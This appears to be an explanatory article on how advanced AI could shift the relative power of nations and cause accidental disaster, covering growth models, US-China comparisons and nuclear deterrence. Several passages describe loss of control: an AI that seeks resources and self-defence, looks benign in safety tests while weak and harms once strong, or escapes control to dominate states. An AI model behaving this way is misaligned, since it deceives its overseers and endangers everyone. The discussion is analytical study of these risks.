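# Advanced AI and the Power of Nations: Shifts in Relative Power and the Risk of Accidental Disaster

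## What are the two consequences, and why are they named together?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do most of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. Writers on world politics often say it could have two large consequences. It could change which nations are powerful, fast enough to upset the relations between them, and it could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. A government might welcome a change in its own country's standing, but nobody stands to gain from an accident on the scale these writers have in mind. Yet authors keep naming the two together in research agendas, company statements and treaty proposals, sometimes as a pair but more often in a longer list.

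### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and "advanced AI" covers both. Definitions vary slightly between authors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reserves "superintelligence" for machines vastly better than people at all important tasks. People disagree about how close AGI and superintelligence are. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has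 already arrived.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, and its successors would do better still. Rendall and colleagues extend this feedback loop beyond software to the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them, and they see an early stage of it in the work AI coding agents already do. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rests on assumptions about growth that its leading defenders have not adequately supported. Both consequences could happen without an explosion, since a country could gain on its rivals through steady progress and a badly tested system can fail however fast AI is improving.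 But an explosion would make both larger and leave less time to fix problems.

Relative power is what one state can make others do, or prevent them from doing, compared with what they can do to it. A technology that strengthened every country equally would therefore leave relative power roughly unchanged. A power shift is any large change in relative power between states. A power transition is a power shift in which a challenger catches up with or overtakes the leading state. If the leader used AI to pull further ahead, that would be a power shift but not a power transition.

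The most extreme shift in power would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one route to it (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A group that is slightly ahead automates AI research, its lead compounds, and it gains economic, industrial and finally military dominance.

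Accidental disaster means catastrophic harm that nobody intended, and it takes two forms. The first is inadvertent war and other operational accidents, which result from error, misreading or machine failure. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. An early-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles has malfunctioned, but its operators could still switch it off. In a loss of control, the system may be working extremely well toward goals its makers do not share. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, draws a similar distinction in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) between systems that strategically pursue dangerous goals and systems that make "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations".

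### Chosen wars and mistaken wars

War can result from a shift in relative power or from an accident, so its cause determines which category it belongs to. A preventive war, which a state begins deliberately because it expects to be weaker later, belongs with the consequences of power shifts. A war that begins by error belongs with the accidents.

Dafoe groups preventive and inadvertent war together under "preventive, inadvertent, or unmanageable" great-power war, but gives them different causes. Extreme first-strike advantages, power shifts and new destructive capabilities could each tempt a great power into preventive war. AI could make inadvertent war more likely by making crises more complex and less predictable, and by letting them escalate faster than people can manage.

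Some cases are borderline. Suppose a government attacks because it believes a rival is months away from a decisive lead, when the rival is years away or nowhere near one. The government chose the war, but on a false estimate. Such mistakes are easy to make about AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, tests of it are imprecise, and a secret cyberattack might already have compromised one side without its knowledge. Two governments could therefore each go to war expecting to win.

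By the rule above, a war of this kind counts as a result of a power shift, because a leader decided to fight in order to stop a decline. If a leader instead launches missiles because a faulty system reports an incoming attack, the war is an accident. That leader also gives an order, but believes the war has already started, and neither side chose it in advance. The distinction is thin, since better information about a rival's AI would help prevent the first war, which rests on a misjudgment, just as better sensors would help prevent the second. Any count of wars caused by power shifts and wars caused by mistakes will therefore depend a little on who classifies them.

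### The pairing in the texts

Safety and rivalry both appear in the abstract of Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which describes a dispute about regulation. Several authors wanted rules to slow the field down, to allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and sometimes pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. But the abstract treats rivalry as an obstacle to regulation, and does not present a change in the power of nations as a separate consequence.

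Two years later, in an extended abstract on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explicitly pair two effects that advanced AI might have: "a disruptive change in international power relations and a risk of inadvertent disaster". They cite nine authors who had already raised the fear of an AI accident, the earliest in 1999. Their own contribution is to compare both dangers with the nuclear case.

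They think drones and other automated weapons would not change the balance of power much, because a state that lags slightly can still deter rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion could change it far more, because a rival only a few months behind might end up many technological generations behind.

The risk of accidental disaster has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal check came only after the tests. So there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avert a serious risk of global catastrophe. They might face that choice with AI, because the danger arises during development, before anyone uses the technology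 against an enemy.

Anthropic also gave two reasons for concern, but divided them differently. One is the technical alignment problem, the difficulty of building systems that reliably pursue what their makers want once those systems rival their makers in intelligence. Anthropic compared this to a chess novice's trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. The other is disruption, which covers more than shifts in power between nations. Rapid progress would also change employment, macroeconomics, and power structures within nations. Anthropic expected the two risks to compound each other. A company that builds AI has an interest in the claim that AI will be momentous, and Anthropic conceded that its work might bias its expectations about progress.

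Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, and the gradual erosion of values under competition. This list does not name the two consequences as a pair. The third source covers loss of control, and the second includes a power shift as a possible cause of preventive war. The abstract also lists "shifts and volatility in national power" among other challenges, including labour displacement, inequality and an AI race that sacrifices safety. Dafoe notes that focusing on extreme risks need not imply that they are probable, a caution that applies to most of this literature.

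Dafoe also lists four dangers in a later text with the same short title, *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. There Dafoe broadens totalitarianism to inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, and connects the control of AI to the older problem of political order, which is how a society keeps its armies, corporations and parties answerable. Dafoe discusses relative power most fully outside the list of dangers, in a discussion of AI as a general purpose technology, one that feeds into many other processes as electricity and the steam engine do. Countries that harness strategic general purpose technologies, Dafoe writes, gain relative wealth and power. Anyone who cites Dafoe for the two consequences has to select them from this larger scheme.

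Other papers group the risks differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, names human extinction from misaligned AI, geopolitical instability, and misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people using AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists escalation between great powers, catastrophic terrorism, and loss of control. Both include some form of rivalry between states and some form of losing control, while the other entries vary.

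A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argues that the real danger for a country is that the perception of an AI race will push everyone into deploying unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. The accidents it describes come from human haste, and it dismisses the fear of a robot uprising altogether. So even writers who weigh power against accident may be considering only one form of accident.

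### Why the two go together

Power shifts and accidents can both happen without anyone intending harm, because both follow from what the technology can do. If an AI system multiplies the pace of a country's weapons research, that country's neighbours lose relative power whatever its government intends. A capable system with a badly chosen goal can also do harm without malice. Shulman and Armstrong rely here on Stephen Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals could have reason to seek more resources and a better defence against attack, because both help with a wide variety of goals. A system with a badly chosen goal might look benevolent in safety tests while it is weak, then do great harm once it is strong.

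The point is weaker than it looks when applied to shifts in power. A shift does damage only if someone exploits the new advantage or reacts drastically out of fear. Both are human choices, even when they aren't wicked.

Both consequences could also be global and hard to reverse. This is especially true of the accident, which Shulman and Armstrong say deserves special ethical attention because it threatens extinction. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably still leave survivors who could rebuild, but AI systems that killed billions probably would not. A national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could also be permanent if its holder used it to entrench itself, and they mention permanent totalitarianism as one possibility. Ordinary shifts in power are temporary, though. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted from 1945 to 1949.

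The strongest connection between the two consequences is that both affect whether states would hold back. Shulman and Armstrong start from the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that people who could produce an intelligence explosion might choose not to. The risk of catastrophe is a reason for that restraint, but the prospect of overwhelming military advantage is a reason to continue. The incentives are lopsided because an accident would threaten all of humanity, while the gains from being first would go to a few. Shulman and Armstrong promised a formal model of such a race, and *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents one in which each team has an incentive to finish first by skimping on safety.

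The prospect of a shift in power can also give states a reason to control AI. Shulman and Armstrong argue that nuclear deterrence has been stable enough to keep one more nuclear state from being an overwhelming threat. By contrast, an AI capable of producing an intelligence explosion would expose every state to either accidental catastrophe or domination by whoever built it. States would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. But control would also be harder to arrange. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which makes cheating hard to detect, and a successful cheat might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

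Without the prospect of gaining power, it is hard to see why any government would risk an accidental disaster, and that risk complicates what would otherwise be a fairly simple case for racing to develop advanced AI. The two consequences are also connected for people who do not care which country leads. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that alarm at the technological rise of China and other Asian nations could feed a sense of an arms race, which could then hinder international coordination and discourage safety precautions.

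### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, start from the AI race, a competition in which each side speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get there first. They count three risks for a country that enters one: a rival could overtake the country, the country could trigger a war, or humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They regard the first two as familiar from past arms races and only loss of control as new.

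The three risks that Rendall and colleagues describe (being overtaken, loss of control and war) cover the same two consequences. Being overtaken is a shift in relative power seen from the losing side, and loss of control is one of the two forms of accidental disaster. War, which they treat as a single risk, belongs under both. They discuss states that might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, which would be a response to a shift in power. They also worry that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would leave less time to think in a crisis, which could lead to war by accident.

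The scheme covers the danger that a race adds, and specialists disagree about how large a share of the total that is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the American research organisation RAND, debates whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a two-sided race to superintelligence has begun. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing, though American talk of a race might provoke it to.

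They still insist that students of international relations cannot leave loss of control to engineers. Scholars in that field use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. If the superintelligence behind that advantage escaped control, it might end up at the top instead.

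## How could AI change the relative power of nations?

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could change the relative power of nations. AI could change how well states project force and deter attacks, which resources a powerful state needs, and how well governments understand their rivals. Pruet and colleagues wrote the paper for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, after interviewing senior figures in American national security. None of the interviewees felt confident predicting the outcome.

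*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how AGI's arrival might cause the United States or China to gain or lose power. It covers only those two countries. The ways to lose power are easy to overlook, but Pruet and colleagues point out that a country could spend heavily on the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than rivals who invested more wisely in AI or in something else.

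### Economic growth

Economic growth is the most general way AI could change the relative power of nations, because a richer country can pay for a larger army and more research. Pruet and colleagues note that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that merchant ships used to find their longitude. It also helped European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them.

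Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose the leading country has an economy of 30 units and grows by 2% a year, while its challenger has an economy of 20 and grows at a rate g. The challenger draws level after t years, where

20 × (1 + g)^t = 30 × 1.02^t, so t = ln(1.5) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.02).

If AI raises the challenger's growth to 5%, it overtakes the leader in about 14 years. At 10% it needs only about 5.4 years.

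The same arithmetic can widen the leader's advantage. If the larger economy grows by 10% a year and the smaller one by 2%, the leader goes from 1.5 times the challenger's size to about 3.2 times in a decade. If both grow by 10%, the ratio stays at 1.5. A temporary head start can permanently widen the gap. If the challenger grows by 2% a year for five years before matching the leader's 10%, the ratio rises to about 2.2 and stays there.

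Researchers disagree about how much growth AI would bring. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraced AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster, though RAND did not offer this as a prediction. If only the challenger in the example added those points to its 2% growth, it would overtake the leader in about 11 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds it plausible in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots also automate physical work. If the leader grew by 30% a year and the challenger by 2%, the leader's economy would be about 17 times as large as the challenger's after ten years.

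No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade. So far, much of AI's visible effect on growth comes from spending on AI. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

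### Science and weapons

AI could also make a country stronger by speeding up its research. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times the combined total of the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Pruet and colleagues link research on this scale to American military dominance since the Second World War. They think private companies may now spend more on advanced AI than nearly any government spends on military research. If so, governments that can use this AI will gain a second research effort about as large as their own.

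If AI made research ten times faster, each decade would produce a century's worth of military science. This could include undersea sensors that might find nuclear-armed submarines. But armed forces plan and buy their equipment over decades, so a country might still be receiving ships that its rival already knew how to defeat.

Experts disagree about whether AI will accelerate science this much. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI that makes good predictions from incorrect theories might keep researchers attached to those theories for longer. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still called it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of its own. Models have since produced original results in mathematics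 and cryptography, which makes scepticism harder to defend. But a new missile, unlike a proof, needs materials, test flights and a production line, and AI may speed up these steps much less than it speeds up the thinking.

Faster science need not favour the country that is already ahead. Neil Thompson, an innovation researcher at MIT whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, expects that new places would start producing new things. He says this would change the balance of power if it happened quickly and all over the world.

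### Planning and conventional force

Better planning could help an army win with the weapons it already has. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's horizon as the number of decisions ahead for which it can reliably work out the consequences. Some military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly only several steps later. If the trouble appears at the seventh step, a planner that improves from four steps to six still falls into the trap, while one that improves from six to seven avoids it. The advantage from better AI could therefore arrive in jumps, and the side with the longer horizon could set traps that the other side cannot see.

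This argument is easiest to accept for games like chess, where both players see the whole board. Commanders work with missing and false information, so the seventh step of a plan may depend on a bridge they don't know is down. Pruet and colleagues allow for this by counting only the steps a system can evaluate under realistic noise. They offer no evidence of how many steps today's models can evaluate under those conditions.

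AI also changes weapons, and this may be eroding the United States' military advantage. Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI help smaller states and armed groups fight stronger opponents, and that the conflict with Iran was America's first experience of this. In Scharre's view, the United States will not have the kind of lead in these technologies that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Shulman and Armstrong expected drones to change the balance of power very little, but they did not discuss the possibility Scharre describes, that the leading power gradually loses its ability to use force cheaply against weak opponents.

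Mass production could reverse that trend. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Cheap drones would then help small states only until a large industrial power made far more of them.

### Intelligence and foresight

A government that can guess its rivals' plans can prepare for them or bargain harder. Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secret that AI might uncover. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what ministers said in a private meeting about going to war. An AI system might infer much of that conversation from patterns in the ministers' public behaviour, without a spy or a leak.

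Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, so anyone clever enough can discover them independently. British intelligence, for example, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but researchers outside government rediscovered it years later and published it. A capable AI system could make such rediscoveries routine. A state whose security depends on a secret weapon design could then lose that protection even if no one steals the design.

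AI could also make new secrets easier to create. A government could make an important discovery inside a small data centre, where a rival's satellites may detect nothing. Old advantages would then disappear faster and new ones would appear with less warning, making estimates of relative power less reliable even if nobody's actual power had changed.

### Computing capacity

All these routes require computing power, so Pruet and colleagues ask whether it could become a decisive national resource. Countries need it both to train models and to run them. A government that owned the best model in the world but could run only a few copies would get little research out of it. Pruet and colleagues therefore propose measuring a country's "National Inference Compute", the amount of AI output of a given quality that it can sustain. They also propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect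 the country's computing power in an emergency. A country with many scattered private data centres might have a lot of computing power but be slow to redirect it.

Nobody knows whether ten times as much computing power would let a country make discoveries decisively faster. If the most useful AI requires far more computing power than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If it requires very little, small groups could develop dangerous weapons. Models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. If this continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many others first.

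AI might also make older resources less valuable. Before the First World War, German chemists invented the Haber-Bosch process, which made Germany's explosives industry less dependent on natural saltpetre. Researchers now use AI to look for substitutes for rare earth elements. If they succeed, countries that use their control of these elements as leverage will have less influence.

### The case for a decisive lead

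All these advantages could be temporary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, used it to mean an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Aschenbrenner explains how a lead in superintelligence might become that large. The leading country would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each far more capable than the best humans. They would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would build the new weapons in enormous numbers. A lead of one to three years could be enough. A few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion happened quickly, because a country could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman systems in that time.

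Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a historical comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison shows how much a few decades of technology can be worth. But the coalition's soldiers already had guided bombs and better tank sights, and had trained with them for years. A country two years ahead in AI research would still have to design such weapons, build them and train people to use them (or build machines that need no training). Aschenbrenner expects AI to do this work too, so the analogy supports the conclusion only for readers who already accept that an intelligence explosion would speed up manufacturing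 too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

### Spread and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks technological power depends on which country spreads a technology most widely through its economy, and that most people focus too much on which country invents it. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview, he applies this to the Industrial Revolution. He argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because it adopted better ironworking and machinery across its whole economy, though the fast-growing cotton industry usually gets the attention. That adoption took a long time. Electricity also spread slowly, since the first factories to use it just replaced the steam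 engine with an electric motor.

If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in building models will matter much less than having enough engineers, managers and technicians to put the models to use. A country could even become more powerful by using AI that it did not invent.

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, made a related argument about armies in a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which changed war only after armed forces had reorganised themselves around it. Aircraft carriers show how much organisation matters. Britain's navy had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the point more bluntly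 to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Horowitz also expected AI from commercial companies to spread quickly to many militaries, which would shorten any lead.

Ding and Horowitz base their arguments on technologies that people had to learn to use. AGI might be different, because a system that can do nearly any mental job could also rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and redesign its supply chain. That would speed up adoption, but regulators would still have to approve changes and generals would still have to trust the system. Ding and Aschenbrenner probably disagree mainly about how much of the work of adopting AI can be done by AI itself.

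### Theft and imitation

A country can also lose its lead if rivals copy its technology. Aschenbrenner, who makes the most forceful case for a decisive lead, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms account for at least half of progress in AI, and that American laboratories might soon have an algorithmic lead worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he also thought that security at these laboratories was so poor that a single theft could erase the lead. In his view, China could steal the algorithms, or even steal the finished model and start its own intelligence explosion.

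Developers can copy a model's capabilities without breaking into the systems of the company that made it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises research on "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract capabilities for use in their own models. Chinese laboratories also innovate. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan described designs that use only part of a model to process each piece of text, and new methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that reduce the computing power and memory a model needs.

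A stolen model still needs chips, however, so a thief with a fifth of the victim's computing power might get much less research out of it. Distillation requires an existing model to imitate, so it helps a follower stay close behind but does not by itself put the follower ahead. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from early 2026, adds that governments can make catching up easier or harder through policies such as export controls on chips.

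### A model of when leads grow

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, turns this disagreement into a mathematical model. A leader and a follower compete, and the model tracks the gaps between them. Without the limits that hardware sets, and once the leader's head start has faded, its core is two equations. If x is the gap in the quality of the two sides' AI and z is the gap in how widely they use it, then

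dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz.

The numbers a and b describe how each gap would change by itself, and are negative if the follower catches up by copying. β measures how much a country learns about building AI from using it, and ρ measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. Even when a and b are both negative, the gaps grow if βρ is larger than ab, because the leader then learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy.

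Two of Sytsma's scenarios illustrate this. In the first, AI runs into a "scaling wall", with a and b both −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The lead shrinks because βρ (0.005) is smaller than ab (0.0625). In the second, a and b are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ (0.81) is larger than ab (0.04). This happens without an intelligence explosion, which would correspond to a positive a, meaning that the gap in quality widens by itself.

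Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion.

These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not the odds of domination. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so roughly five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion from the start. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances. Comparing runs with and without an explosion is more informative than the totals. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, only 82 produced a 100-fold gap, and those gaps were easier to prevent. When the follower responded only after the leader's income had reached five times its own, the strongest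 countermeasures stopped about 93% of them, compared with 12% in runs with an explosion.

The model therefore partly supports both sides. A lead can last without an intelligence explosion, but the enormous and nearly irreversible leads that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe mostly depend on one.

### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies still offer the strongest public models in late 2026, some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In an October 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt describe the two countries' strengths as nearly opposite. The United States has the most advanced chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plentiful power and a strong manufacturing base but lacks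 the best chips.

The figures below come from Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the American policy organisation SCSP (2025), and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which uses estimates by Microsoft.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Segal |
| Share of world GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Segal |
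| Electricity generated, 2022 | about 4,439 TWh | about 8,950 TWh | SCSP |
| Working-age people who use AI, November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | CSIS |
| The same, in numbers of people | 57.9 million | 150.4 million | CSIS |

The largest American advantage is in computing power, where the United States had about five times as much as China in May 2025. That advantage depends partly on Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC is still irreplaceable, according to the Foreign Affairs essay by Ferguson and coauthors. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. More electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips today, but if China learns to make good chips in large numbers, it may be able to power them sooner than the United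 States could.

The adoption figures favour the United States per person and China in total. Neither quite measures the adoption Ding has in mind, because they count people who ask a chatbot for recipes but not factories that reorganise production around AI. Chinese policy puts more weight on industrial use. Experts at a meeting on AGI described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) contrasted American companies' pursuit of frontier breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy, which aims to spread AI through existing industries. But Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, doubts that China is good at this, citing its slow adoption of other information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers.

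Forecasts about this rivalry have a mixed record. *AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, reports that the experts consulted thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, though it might do better at integrating existing technology. By September 2026, CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, and customers around the world were adopting free Chinese models. China still has not overtaken the American laboratories, but it has stayed closer to them than the experts' forecast suggested. Its supposed advantage in integration does not yet show up in the share of its people who use AI.

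Money may determine how long either country can keep this up. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments, and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the United States spent slightly more on interest on its debt (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). AI could ease this problem if it raised growth enough to pay for itself, but could worsen it if the investments failed.

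### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier models and little of the computing power needed to build one. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China together control 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine-learning researchers. Other countries have to use models, chips or cloud services that come largely from these two. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare the result to an empire, because other states become dependent even if neither power tries to coerce them.

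Segal says the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to escape this position. Each wants an advantage in some part of the industry, such as energy or chips, that would make others depend on it in turn. They also hope that using AI well will matter at least as much as inventing it. Ding's account of the Industrial Revolution supports that hope. Free Chinese models make it cheaper to act on because a country can run them on its own machines, though it would still need someone to sell it those machines.

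These plans would probably fail in an intelligence explosion. Segal writes that the middle powers will never catch up if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and need enormous amounts of power and capital. A country that used AI only through foreign suppliers might still grow quickly, but its relative power would fall because the supplier could grow faster and threaten to cut it off.

### The companies

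American power increasingly depends on AI built by a few private companies. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Governments funded much of the work behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but they are mostly customers for AI and know less about it than the people selling it.

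Control over something that governments need is better evidence of an AI company's power than its market value. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. People often compare companies' market values with the size of national economies, which is misleading because a market value is what investors would pay to own a company, while the size of an economy is what it produces in a single year. CSIS, for example, notes that Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had a market value of $5 trillion, more than the German economy.

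Even the United States has had trouble managing its relationship with AI companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's attempt to limit the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk, while American forces were still relying on its model Claude in operations in Iran. Any estimate of American power that simply adds up the computing capacity of American companies assumes that those companies and the government will cooperate.

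Companies also influence how governments see the competition. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anthropic may well be right, but it would also profit from policies that favour American AI companies. If governments come to agree that AI decides which nations are powerful, they may not leave it to private companies. One scenario that Pavel and colleagues put to their experts in 2023 was a government takeover of American AI development, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

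## Could AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

A country with a large lead in AI might still be unable to impose its will on a rival that has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Such a rival could destroy the attacker's largest cities even after a very successful attack. So whether an AI lead could lead to the kind of domination that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe depends heavily on whether AI could take this capability away.

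*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might give a state either of two advantages over its adversaries. The smaller, "subnuclear dominance", would let the state subdue them, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but would leave nuclear deterrence in place. The larger, a "strategic monopoly", would remove deterrence too.

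### Why a weaker state can hold out

The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, starts from Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its soldiers, tanks and factories compared with the invader's. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would still be secure if AI multiplied the size of the American economy.

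Nuclear-armed states can still fight each other. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear-armed states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Deterrence therefore protects a government's survival much better than a disputed island. It doesn't protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and a country that leads in AI might dominate them whether or not deterrence holds among the great powers.

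### How complete a first strike must be

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight.

Destroying them requires near perfection. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The number left is

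200 × (1 − 0.95) = 10,

which is enough to hit ten cities. Now suppose the attacker also has a missile shield that stops each incoming warhead with a probability of 90%. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even with both of these impressive systems, the attacker would have roughly a two-in-three chance of losing at least one city.

Strategists disagree about whether destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal is worth anything. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the other 10% would be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that is right, AI could make a country's threats to escalate more believable, and so give it more leverage, without making a perfect strike possible.

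### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons on submarines are usually the hardest to destroy before they are launched. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time.

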